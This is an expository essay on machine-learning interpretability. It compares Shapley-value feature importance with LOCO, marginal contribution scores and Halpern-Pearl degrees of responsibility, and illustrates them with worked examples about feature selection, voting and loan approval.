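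Suppose we want to predict the weight of a parcel's contents from its gross weight, the weight of its packaging and the postage, which rises in steps with gross weight. The Markov boundary is gross weight and packaging weight. Postage is informative by itself, but adds nothing once we know the gross weight. If heavy boxes are no more likely than light ones to hold heavy goods, packaging weight is uninformative by itself, but we need to subtract it from the gross weight to get the weight of the contents. So we can't find the boundary by testing features one at a time.

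### A payoff that measures accuracy

Most of the scores so far divide the output of one prediction. To get one number per feature for a whole data set of $m$ people, SHAP users usually average the sizes of these scores:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m|\phi_{ij}|$$

*φ-Table* (2025) uses this average to decide which features to include in a summary of a model. The average measures how far a feature moves the model's output, but not whether the output gets closer to the truth. For example, the outcome might equal $x_1$ while a badly trained model outputs $x_1 + x_2$. If the two features are independent and equally spread around zero, they have the same average, even though the developer should keep $x_1$ and drop $x_2$.

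The alternative is to change the payoff. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a "feature selection game" in which the payoff of a set of features is how well a model using them fits the data. If the payoff in the bad model is minus its mean squared error and each feature has variance 1, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores −1. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) divides up the reduction in a model's error this way.

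In the remaining examples, the payoff for a set of features is the explained variance, which is how much the best model using those features reduces the mean squared error compared with always predicting the average. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) recommends Shapley values for selection partly because efficiency gives a "unique and equitable distribution of the total worth". But a feature's equitable share of what all the features achieve together may be a poor guide to whether to keep it.

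### Three copies of the best predictor

Suppose A, B and C are independent and explain 1, 1.44 and 0.5 units of variance. The data set contains B three times, perhaps because three departments recorded the same measurement. Together, the five columns explain 2.94 units.

A adds 1 and C adds 0.5 wherever they come in the order, so those are their Shapley scores. Whichever copy of B comes first adds 1.44, and the other two add nothing. Each copy comes first among the three in a third of the orders, so it scores 0.48.

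A developer who can afford two features and takes the two highest scores gets A and C, which explain 1.5. A and one copy of B would explain 2.44. The strongest predictor has come last because somebody recorded it three times. (A Markov boundary consists of A, C and any one copy of B, so there are three of them.)

Ranking features by the average size of their ordinary SHAP scores can give the right answer here, but only by luck, because scores under marginal removal depend on how training splits the weight among the copies of B. In a linear model with normally distributed features, the top two are B and A if one copy of B gets all the weight, but A and C again if the three copies share it equally.

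### What the axioms do to a selection

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley Values for Feature Selection*, argue that this kind of failure comes from the axioms themselves, which can work against the goals of feature selection. In one of their toy games, three passengers share a taxi and receive scores of 1, 3 and 6. Those are the Shapley values when, for example, the passengers would pay 3, 7 and 10 alone and a shared ride costs as much as the highest of its passengers' fares. If the fares were explained variance, the third feature would explain all 10 units by itself. A developer could then drop the other two without losing any explained variance, but their scores of 1 and 3 don't show this.

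This result arises because Shapley values satisfy efficiency and because the dummy property is narrow. Efficiency makes the scores add up to the payoff of the full set, although the developer will use a smaller one. *Feature Selection by a Mechanism Design* (2021) replaces the efficiency axiom for this reason. The dummy property doesn't give the first two passengers a zero, because both add something to an empty taxi. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* concludes that giving nonzero scores to features that add nothing beyond the others undermines the use of Shapley values in selection.

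In another of the games, one player has a secret and scores 2, while the other two players score 4 each. These scores arise, for example, if the player with the secret earns nothing alone, either of the others earns 7 alone, the two of them together still earn 7, and adding the secret to either or both raises the total to 10. Picking the two highest scorers would therefore earn 7, while picking the lowest scorer and either of the others would earn 10. The two highest scorers duplicate each other, so symmetry requires their scores to be equal. Equal treatment is fair when sharing out money, but a developer choosing features wants only one of the duplicates.

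Additivity is a less obvious obstacle. Together with the other axioms, it fixes the weight of every feature set in the average regardless of the payoffs, so the average must include sets that no developer would use.

Fryer and colleagues also ran three simulations. Ranking features by the average size of their SHAP scores failed in all three, while SAGE did well in two. So changing the payoff to accuracy helps, and the axioms don't always lead to a bad choice.

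### When no ranking can be right

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, find a failure that can occur without duplicate features. Suppose a final exam result is the sum of three independent skills and some luck. A mock exam result is the sum of the same skills and separate luck, and each skill and each kind of luck has the same variance. The three skills are the Markov boundary of the final result, because the mock exam adds no information once we know them. Yet the mock exam has a Shapley value of 0.26, as a share of the variance in the final result, while each skill has only 0.16.

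| Features kept | Highest Shapley scores | Share explained | Best possible set | Share explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mock exam | 0.56 | Mock exam | 0.56 |
| 2 | Mock exam, one skill | 0.58 | Mock exam, one skill | 0.58 |
| 3 | Mock exam, two skills | 0.63 | All three skills | 0.75 |

The Shapley ranking picks the best single feature and the best pair, but not the best set of three. That set leaves out the best single feature, so any other ranking that starts with that feature will also get the set of three wrong. This is a limitation of rankings in general, so it isn't a fair objection to the Shapley formula.

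In their other example, a feature that affects the outcome only through two others has a score of 0.22, more than those two combined, at 0.09 each. A model that uses the two direct causes predicts correctly 90% of the time, compared with 86% for a model that uses the two features with the highest scores.

These examples also count against reading the scores causally. In a causal network whose structure accounts for every independence in the data, the Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The packaging belongs to the last group, since it and the contents both determine the gross weight. But a high score doesn't show that a feature belongs to any of these groups. The mock exam has the highest score, though it is neither a cause nor an effect of the final result. Ma and Tourani add that a model trained only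 to predict may not reflect causes at all, so explanations of it shouldn't be expected to either. They call their two examples possibility results and leave open how often such cases occur in practice.

The one reassuring theorem they offer isn't true in general. According to it, feature $j$ scores higher than feature $i$ if $j$ makes $i$ uninformative but not the other way round. The parcel example becomes a counterexample when the features are gross weight, packaging and the customer's declared value. Suppose that contents and packaging vary equally, and that the declared value explains 4% of the variance in the contents and is unrelated to the packaging. Given the declared value alone, the packaging provides no information about the contents, so by the theorem the declared value should score higher. But the packaging scores about 0.25 and the declared value about 0.02. The proof doesn't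 account for the packaging becoming informative again once we know the gross weight.

### Leaving one feature out

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a feature is to train it without that feature. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, is the resulting increase in the mean squared error. If $\mu$ is the best prediction from all the features and $\mu_{-j}$ the best without feature $j$,

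$$\psi_j = E\left[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\right] - E\left[(Y-\mu(X))^2\right]$$

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) point out that when the payoff is explained variance, a Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores, one for each set of other features the model might have had. They ask why anyone should care about most of those models, which predict badly. They prefer LOCO partly because the size of its scores is easy to interpret. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of models that must be retrained for accurate estimates grows in proportion to the sample size. They conclude that Shapley values have "little to offer beyond LOCO".

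That is too harsh when features duplicate each other. In the example with three copies of B, LOCO gives each copy a score of 0 because the other two can replace it. A developer who dropped every feature that scored 0 would lose all three copies of the best predictor, whereas she could at least see from a Shapley score of 0.48 that B carries information. *Cost-Aware Agentic Feature Optimization System for Fleet-Scale Ranking Models* (2026), which describes an industrial system for choosing features, gives a similar reason for using Shapley estimates. The system also uses permutation importance, which scrambles one feature at a time, but that method underrates correlated features.

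Verdinelli and Wasserman know about this weakness of LOCO and show that Shapley values share it when a feature has many exact copies. They also object that Shapley values give credit to a feature that merely copies useful ones, but that credit is not a mistake when selecting features, because the copy would predict just as well.

They recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficient, however strong the correlations are. They report that it usually did better than the Shapley value in their simulations. But they want to measure how strongly the outcome depends on a feature, not whether a developer can do without it. Suppose two features each have a coefficient of 1, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The adjusted score of each is 1, but dropping either would raise the error by only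 0.02, which is the number the developer needs.

### The largest contribution instead of the average

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, go the other way and score a feature by the most it adds to any set:

$$I(f) = \max_{S}\,\left[v(S\cup\{f\})-v(S)\right]$$

Catav and colleagues consider a scientist looking for genes related to a disease. In their example, the outcome occurs if $f_1$ is present together with $f_2$ or $f_3$, and the payoff is the information the features give about the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Adding three duplicates of $f_1$ cuts its score to 0.15 and raises the others to 0.18. A scientist who measured several proteins connected with a suspected mechanism would therefore make each of them look less important. A feature's largest contribution doesn't change when duplicates are added, and they prove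 that it is the only score satisfying their axioms.

One axiom requires a feature's score to be at least as large as the contribution it makes when added to all the other features. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) rejects this axiom because it can give credit to a feature with no causal connection to the outcome, such as a parcel's packaging when the outcome is its contents. The objection is sensible for someone studying causes, but the packaging deserves credit if the goal is to predict the contents.

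The largest contribution is no better for choosing a small set, though. Each copy of B now scores 1.44, ahead of A and C, so the top two features are both copies of B. The next table compares five ways of choosing from the same five columns. In the last two, the developer repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring feature and recalculates all the scores until she has the number of features she wants.

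| Method | Best two, and variance explained | Best three, and variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley ranking | A, C: 1.5 | A, C, B: 2.94 |
| LOCO ranking | A, C: 1.5 | A, C, B: 2.94 |
| Largest contribution | B, B: 1.44 | B, B, B: 1.44 |
| Shapley, recalculated | A, B: 2.44 | A, B, B: 2.44 |
| LOCO, recalculated | A, B: 2.44 | A, B, C: 2.94 |

Only the last method finds the best set both times. It removes two copies of B, one at a time, and by then the third copy's score has risen from 0 to 1.44. But it can still fail: in the exam example, it would start by removing the mock exam, which belongs in the best set of two.

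No fixed score that treats copies alike could pick the best set of features at every size. B would have to rank first to be chosen as the best single feature, but its copies would then tie with it and take second place. Covert and colleagues observe that methods that return a set instead of scores have a different kind of symmetry, in which either of two interchangeable features may be in the chosen set. These methods have no counterpart to efficiency or additivity, and the properties they do have aren't enough to single out one method. A developer who gives up the Shapley axioms therefore loses the guarantee of uniqueness as well.

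### Selection on real data

Evidence from trained models is more mixed than the worked examples suggest. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) ranked the features of several real data sets, kept the top 20%, and trained a random forest on them. In tests that added features in order of rank, its Shapley-based ranking consistently beat the other methods it tried. The result favors Shapley values, but it comes from the paper that proposed the method.

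*Cutpurse* (2026) compares choosing features by SHAP ranking with choosing them at random in an attack that copies a model by querying it. It measures how closely the copy agrees with the original for five types of model on six data sets. SHAP did better in 19 of the 30 combinations, by as much as 9.8 percentage points for a decision tree that classifies mushrooms. But it did 11.2 points worse for a logistic regression on the same data, and the average difference was −0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to 1.35. A copy can agree with an inaccurate model, so these results are only indirect evidence about how to build a good one.

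*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, though it leaves out SHAP. It ran 15 selection methods, including random choice, on 71 real data sets and trained five types of model on the chosen features. Three simple rankings gave the best combinations of accuracy and speed. Two come from decision trees and random forests, and the third, the F-test, rates each feature by its own association with the outcome. The F-test would miss the packaging and choose all three copies of B, so its success suggests that such cases seldom determine the result on data like these.

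The methods that should handle redundancy better, including LOCO and stepwise searches, were slow and did badly, partly because of the test's rules. Each method had an hour, and if it ran out of time, the rest of its set was filled with randomly chosen features. One backward search ran out of time in up to 47% of its runs. For data sets of up to 100 features, the sets also ranged from a sixth to five sixths of the features, and a large set has room for a few duplicates.

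The test also measured how well the methods avoided artificial noise features. A method based on Markov blankets did worse than random choice. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that it may have been removing redundant real features, which this measure penalizes. The test is therefore a good check on whether a method avoids noise, but not on whether it finds a Markov boundary.

### When a ranking is good enough

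A developer can choose features by their Shapley ranking alone if each feature adds the same amount to whatever set it joins, because the highest-scoring features then form the best set of any given size. Real features rarely meet this condition exactly. The developer loses less by relying on the ranking when the features come closer to meeting it and when she can keep more of them.

A ranking can also serve as a first pass. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well a language model will perform after further training, started with more than 50 candidate features. It used SHAP scores to rank them and check that their effects had the expected direction, then dropped features until removing any more would violate a set criterion, which left 24. Whatever the ranking, the developer can test her choice by retraining the model with one feature swapped for another. If she had picked A and C, replacing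 C with any copy of B would raise the explained variance from 1.5 to 2.44.

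## What caused the outcome: actual causation and degree of responsibility

A developer choosing features wants to know which ones generally help the model predict. After the model approves a loan, people may want to know what caused that particular approval. Philosophers call this a question of actual causation, to distinguish it from general claims such as "smoking causes cancer".

Courts and philosophers usually start with the but-for test, under which a factor caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. For the applicant with no guarantor, the high income is a but-for cause of the approval. But if she also has a guarantor, neither qualification is a but-for cause, because she would still have been approved with only the other.

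*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a well-known example in which the test goes wrong even more clearly. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Her throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause cuts off another that would have had the same effect.

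### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution is to apply the but-for test in a slightly different situation from the actual one. They published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. The 2001 version is the one that Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use to measure responsibility. It describes the situation with variables, and with equations that show how some variables determine others. A factor is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

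1. The factor and the outcome both actually happened.
2. We can set some of the other variables to chosen values, called a contingency, so that (a) changing the factor now prevents the outcome, and (b) leaving the factor alone preserves the outcome, even if we put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
3. The factor includes nothing superfluous, so "Suzy threw and sneezed" is not a cause.

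For the applicant with both qualifications, the contingency is removing her guarantor. The lender still approves her, but would refuse her if she also lacked the income, so the income is a cause. The guarantor is a cause by the same reasoning.

The bottle example needs two more variables, one for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. If we take away Billy's throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. If we take away Suzy's throw instead, the bottle breaks only if Billy throws, which satisfies (a). But his rock did not hit the bottle, and if we set that variable back to its actual value, the bottle does not break even though he throws. His throw therefore fails (b). Without the two extra variables, both throws would count as causes, so the result depends on which variables we include.

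### From cause to degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern measure how far a factor was from being a but-for cause. If $k$ is the smallest number of variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the factor, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A factor that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone and has a degree of 1, while the five opponents have 0. The applicant with both qualifications gets 1/2 for each. The applicant with only the income gets 1 for it and 0 for the absent guarantor, whose Shapley score was −1/8.

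Degree of responsibility ignores what people knew or intended, so it is not moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deal with knowledge by defining a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they believed before they acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

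### Three voters

We can compare responsibility with Shapley scores in a small example, a majority vote among three people. The output is 1 if the motion passes, and we compute the Shapley scores by treating each vote as a fair coin flip.

| Votes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, −1/6 |

Before any votes are known, the chance that the motion passes is 1/2. If it passes unanimously, the three voters share the remaining 1/2 equally. If it passes 2–1, learning of the opposing vote first lowers the forecast from 1/2 to 1/4, learning of it second lowers the forecast from 3/4 to 1/2, and learning of it last changes nothing. These changes average −1/6, which leaves 2/3 for the two supporters to share.

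In the unanimous vote, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2 because one other person would have had to switch before that voter's vote was decisive. Each voter's Shapley value is 1/6 because learning their vote raises the forecast by 1/6 on average. If one voter switches, both scores double for each remaining supporter. Responsibility doubles because the supporter's vote is now decisive, and the Shapley value doubles because the vote is more informative when the other votes no longer determine the outcome without it.

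The opponent's responsibility and Shapley score differ more. Her responsibility is 0 because she did nothing to bring about the result, but somebody with no vote would also get 0. The Shapley scores distinguish the two, with −1/6 for the opponent and 0 for the bystander. Her vote is irrelevant in the logical sense, since the other two guarantee the result, so critics would count her −1/6 as an error. I find it less objectionable than the absent guarantor's −1/8, although both arise in the same way, because it seems natural to record that she voted against the motion.

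Degrees of responsibility are also not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election. Unlike Shapley scores, they do not depend on how likely each vote was. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, uses a small classifier in an example that amounts to a 3–0 majority vote. If one voter supports the winning side only a quarter of the time, she scores 1/4 and the others score 3/16 each. If she supports it three quarters of the time, she scores 1/12 and the others score about 0.15 each. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 in both cases.

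### The smallest change that includes a feature

Responsibility seems to follow directly from contrastive explanations (CXps), which are minimal sets of features whose change can alter a prediction. If the smallest CXp containing a feature has $m$ members, we can change the other $m-1$ without altering the prediction, because the set is minimal. Changing the feature as well can then alter the prediction, so its degree of responsibility is at least $1/m$.

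However, the degree of responsibility can be higher than $1/m$, and even a feature in no CXp can get a positive degree. Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed the problem in the 2001 definition with an example. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. Only C's action matters, and it forms the only CXp. But if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on A's loading the gun. This contingency takes two changes, so A gets a degree of responsibility of 1/3, even though B's gun was never fired.

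The 2005 version excludes this contingency by requiring the outcome to stay the same when we make only some of the changes. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't shoot, the prisoner lives, so A is no longer a cause. With this condition, the degree of responsibility is exactly $1/m$ if the features are yes-or-no and do not affect each other. The contingency's changes alone can't alter the prediction, so any CXp among all the changes must include the feature itself.

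When features have more than two values, responsibility can still give credit to irrelevant features, which is what the critics object to in Shapley scores. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $60,000, and anyone who earns at least $50,000 and has a guarantor. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has no guarantor is refused, and adding a guarantor would not change that. Raising her income to $60,000 would be enough to get her approved, so the only CXp is {income} and the guarantor is irrelevant. But if we raise her income to only $50,000, the lender still refuses her, and adding a guarantor would now change the decision. The absent guarantor therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under both the 2001 and 2005 versions.

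Halpern's 2015 version solves this problem by letting us hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. When a model's inputs don't affect each other, holding them fixed makes no difference, so the causes are exactly the CXps. If an applicant has both qualifications, the only cause of her approval is her income and guarantor together, so each is part of a cause. If we define a feature's responsibility as one over the size of the smallest cause that contains it, that responsibility equals $1/m$ by construction.

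### Which definition to use

The three versions disagree about several other cases that Halpern discusses:

| Possible cause | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suzy's throw, for the broken bottle | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| A's loading the gun, for the prisoner's death | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| An antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned, for the drinker's survival | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
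| A vote for the loser in a 17–2–0 election, for the winner's victory | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

The election in the last row has three candidates, and nobody voted for the third. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the result would have been 9–2–8. One of the two people who voted for the runner-up could then have forced a tie by also switching to the third candidate. Each of those two voters therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/9 for a victory they opposed, nearly as much as the 1/8 for each person who voted for the winner. If the third candidate had not stood, the runner-up's voters would have had a degree of responsibility of 0.

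The 2015 version does better in this table, but Halpern says he knows of no way to argue convincingly that any definition is the right one. All three versions fail in a variant of the coffee case. An assassin, perhaps wanting to make a bodyguard look good, adds poison only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote. The antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival, although the assassin would not have added the poison without it.

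Another approach is to exclude contingencies that are too abnormal. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, combines the definition of actual causation with a theory of what normally happens, so a world in which someone poisons the coffee can be excluded. This fits many people's judgements, but somebody has to decide what is normal. For a lending model, that decision resembles choosing a baseline or deciding which inputs are possible.

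### RESP and the credit data

In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) turn responsibility into a feature score called RESP. The calculation starts by redrawing one feature's value from the population while keeping the others fixed. If a refusal is coded as 1, the score is the probability that the new value leads to approval. They use a probability because some changes would reverse the decision but explain it poorly. Suppose a bank would have approved Alice if she had been born in Luxembourg, but not if she had been born anywhere else. Her place of birth gets a very low score because few people come from Luxembourg.

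If no new value would change the decision, RESP looks for the smallest set $\Gamma$ of other features that we can change without altering the decision, so that redrawing the feature might then alter it. With $e'$ for the input after these changes and $e''$ for the input after the redraw as well, the score is

$$\frac{L(e') - E[L(e'')]}{1+|\Gamma|}$$

where $L$ is the model's decision. If several contingencies of this size work, RESP takes the highest score. In the unanimous vote, each voter gets 1/4, because one other voter has to switch first and a coin flip then changes the result half the time.

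The first step also appears in the Shapley calculation, as the feature's contribution when it joins all the others, which has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley average. RESP uses only this contribution unless it is zero, in which case it uses contingencies.

Stopping at the first non-zero score can have odd effects. Suppose that with a higher income, Alice would be approved if she had been born in any of a group of countries that together account for half the population's births. With the higher income as the contingency, her place of birth would score 1/4. But if being born in Luxembourg would get her approved at her current income, no contingency is needed, and the score is just the tiny chance of being born there. If the bank stopped approving people from Luxembourg, her place of birth would become far more important by this measure.

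Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP with SHAP on credit data with 23 features, published by the scoring company FICO. Their model classified 1,020 people in the test data as high risk. The model's built-in explanation, based on its weights, gave a third ranking of the features. They measured how far each pair of rankings agreed on the top four features with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The average was 0.28 for RESP and the built-in explanation, 0.26 for RESP and SHAP, and 0.21 for SHAP and the built-in explanation.

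Bertossi and colleagues take this as evidence for RESP, but the difference is small. RESP also gave no explanation for 101 people, because the experiment allowed contingencies of only one feature. The built-in explanation is a questionable standard too. For one person, changing an external risk estimate from 61 to 81 would have reversed the decision, but the built-in explanation ranked two features about late payments first, and changing either of those would not have reversed it. If RESP is right about this person, agreement with the built-in explanation isn't a good test of RESP.

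RESP and SHAP also used different populations. For RESP, Bertossi and colleagues drew each feature independently. They show that exact Shapley scores are #P-hard in that setting, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so for SHAP they used the data itself. RESP would hardly work on the data, because it needs to find people who differ from the applicant in only a few features. With 30 features of ten values each and 10,000 people, the chance that a random applicant has any explanation with up to eight other changes is at most about 0.0002. (The published figure is ten times lower, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

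This difference may explain the most striking disagreement between RESP and SHAP. The time since a person's last credit inquiry, excluding inquiries in the past week, was the most common top feature for RESP and never the top feature for SHAP. Bertossi and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's use of the data, where a few known features are enough to single out one person. They expect the disagreement to disappear with a better model of the population. But KernelSHAP, which fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, rarely put this feature first either, so I doubt that the population model is the whole explanation.

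In a second comparison, on 284,807 credit card transactions, Bertossi and colleagues divided the continuous features into ranges. RESP's top features hardly changed between 10 and 500 ranges, but its running time rose from under four minutes to around eleven hours. In theory, responsibility should be easier to compute than exact Shapley scores, which require counting. For binary variables, deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete, and a small number of such decisions is enough to find the smallest contingency. For decision trees with binary features, both responsibility and Shapley scores are easy to compute, since fast methods exist for Shapley scores and for listing all the CXps.

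### ReX and image classifiers

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to images with a tool called ReX. Each pixel has a variable that records whether it is visible or masked, usually by being set to zero. An explanation is a set of visible pixels that produces the original label when all the others are masked, and that no longer does so if any pixel is dropped. This resembles an abductive explanation, but it guarantees the label only when the other pixels take their masked values, rather than for any values they could take.

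ReX's definition of responsibility differs from the one for voters. A pixel's "sufficient responsibility" is one over the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives 1 to a part of an image that is enough by itself to produce the model's output, and 1/5 to a part of a smallest sufficient set of five. Two parts that are both necessary therefore get 1/2 each, and two parts that are each enough get 1 each. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 1 each in the first case and 1/2 each in the second. The two measures agree on 1/6 for an 11–0 vote. At 6–5, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each majority voter 1, but sufficient responsibility is still 1/6 because it takes all six of them to guarantee the result.

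(The published algorithm is less clear. As its accompanying text describes it, it counts how many other parts we can leave masked before masking this one changes the label, which is closer to the voters' measure. The worked example follows the definition.)

ReX can't test every set of pixels, so it approximates:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and test the combinations of visible and masked ones.
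2. Give each rectangle a degree of responsibility, then divide the most responsible ones again.
3. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility.
4. Repeat with 20 random starting divisions and average the results.
5. Reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the model returns the original label.

Chockler and colleagues applied the last step to the rankings from other tools as well, so that they could compare how much of the picture each one needed. These are the average shares for ImageNet photographs with three classifiers:

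| Ranking | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX took about six seconds per image, including this last step. Its explanations were the smallest on all four image collections tested, which is good if the goal is a small sufficient set. But they weren't always the closest match to the object as people had outlined it. On one collection, with ResNet50, 62% of ReX's explanation lay inside the outline, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM.

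Chockler and colleagues tested KernelSHAP's pixel rankings by measuring the model's average confidence while adding pixels in ranked order, and again while removing them in that order. A good ranking should give a high average for adding and a low one for removing, and a random ranking would give the same average for both. KernelSHAP's two averages differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of classifier and image collection, so its rankings, computed with default settings, were apparently close to random. Chockler and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP may not be suited to explaining images. I think the problem was instead poor estimates of the Shapley scores, in which case the results show little about the exact scores.

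GradientSHAP scored much lower on average than ReX when pixels were removed, which people usually take as a good sign. Chockler and colleagues object that a picture may contain several sufficient sets of pixels. ReX found four in a photograph of a starfish, and the model could still recognise the starfish after losing any one of them, as with the applicant who had two qualifications. A ranking that starts with one sufficient set shows what was enough for the outcome, but someone who wants to know what to remove to change it needs pixels from every sufficient set.

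### Inputs that do not affect each other

RESP and ReX both treat a model's inputs as causally independent, so changing one does not affect the others. Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption for images by pointing out that covering part of a picture does not change the rest. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but they don't cause each other. Janzing and colleagues make the same argument for the inputs of any model.

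*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that nearly every masked image ReX creates is outside the distribution the model was trained on, and *3D ReX* (2025), which applies the tool to brain scans, says the choice of a meaningful mask is open to debate. The objections to marginal removal therefore apply to ReX too.

Assuming independence is harder to defend when the question is about the applicant's life instead of the model's inputs. If her income also helped her find a guarantor, a score computed by changing one input at a time leaves out that indirect contribution. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes these indirect effects in a Shapley score, but someone has to supply the causal relations.

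Treating the model as a single step from inputs to output also rules out pre-emption. Suppose a lender's program checks income first, approves anyone with a high income, and looks for a guarantor only if the income is low. For an applicant with both, the guarantor check never runs. If we include the two checks as variables, the case has the same structure as the broken bottle, with income as Suzy and the guarantor as Billy. The income is a cause of the approval and the guarantor isn't. But a program that always ran both checks would give the same output for every input. Calculated from inputs and outputs, each qualification's responsibility is 1/2 and its Shapley score is 1/8 in both programs, so we have to look inside the programs to tell them apart.

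Even then, the degree of responsibility depends on which scenarios we allow. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a degree of 1 if we may consider a scenario in which Billy throws accurately but his rock misses the bottle. If we rule that out, her degree is 1/2, because we must remove Billy's throw before the outcome depends on hers.

### Sharing out responsibility

Responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest contingency. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that the number of such sets of changes does not affect it. For example, one lender approved anyone who either owned a house or had both a high income and at least one of three supports. The applicant had all five. Her CXps are {house, income} and the house together with all three supports. Each support gets a degree of 1/4. The house and the income each get 1/2, even though the house is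 in both CXps and the income is in only one.

This limitation has led several researchers to divide responsibility using the Shapley formula. One method assigns a payoff of 1 to any group that could have changed the outcome and 0 to any other group. This gives the same scores as the critics' "guaranteed or not" payoff, which scored the house well above the income. Those scores also add up to 1, unlike degrees of responsibility.

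*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) objects that Shapley values may assign more blame to those who contribute more to a task. Someone who did most of the work on a failed project could be blamed for another person's mistake. This objection is strong if the payoff measures how much of the work a group did, but weaker if the payoff measures whether the group could have prevented the failure, since the hard-working colleague might then get little or no blame.

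In the elections, each voter's share is 1/11 at 11–0. At 6–5, each majority voter's share is 1/6, while her degree of responsibility is 1. The candidate would have lost without her vote, but the same is true of each of the other five majority voters.
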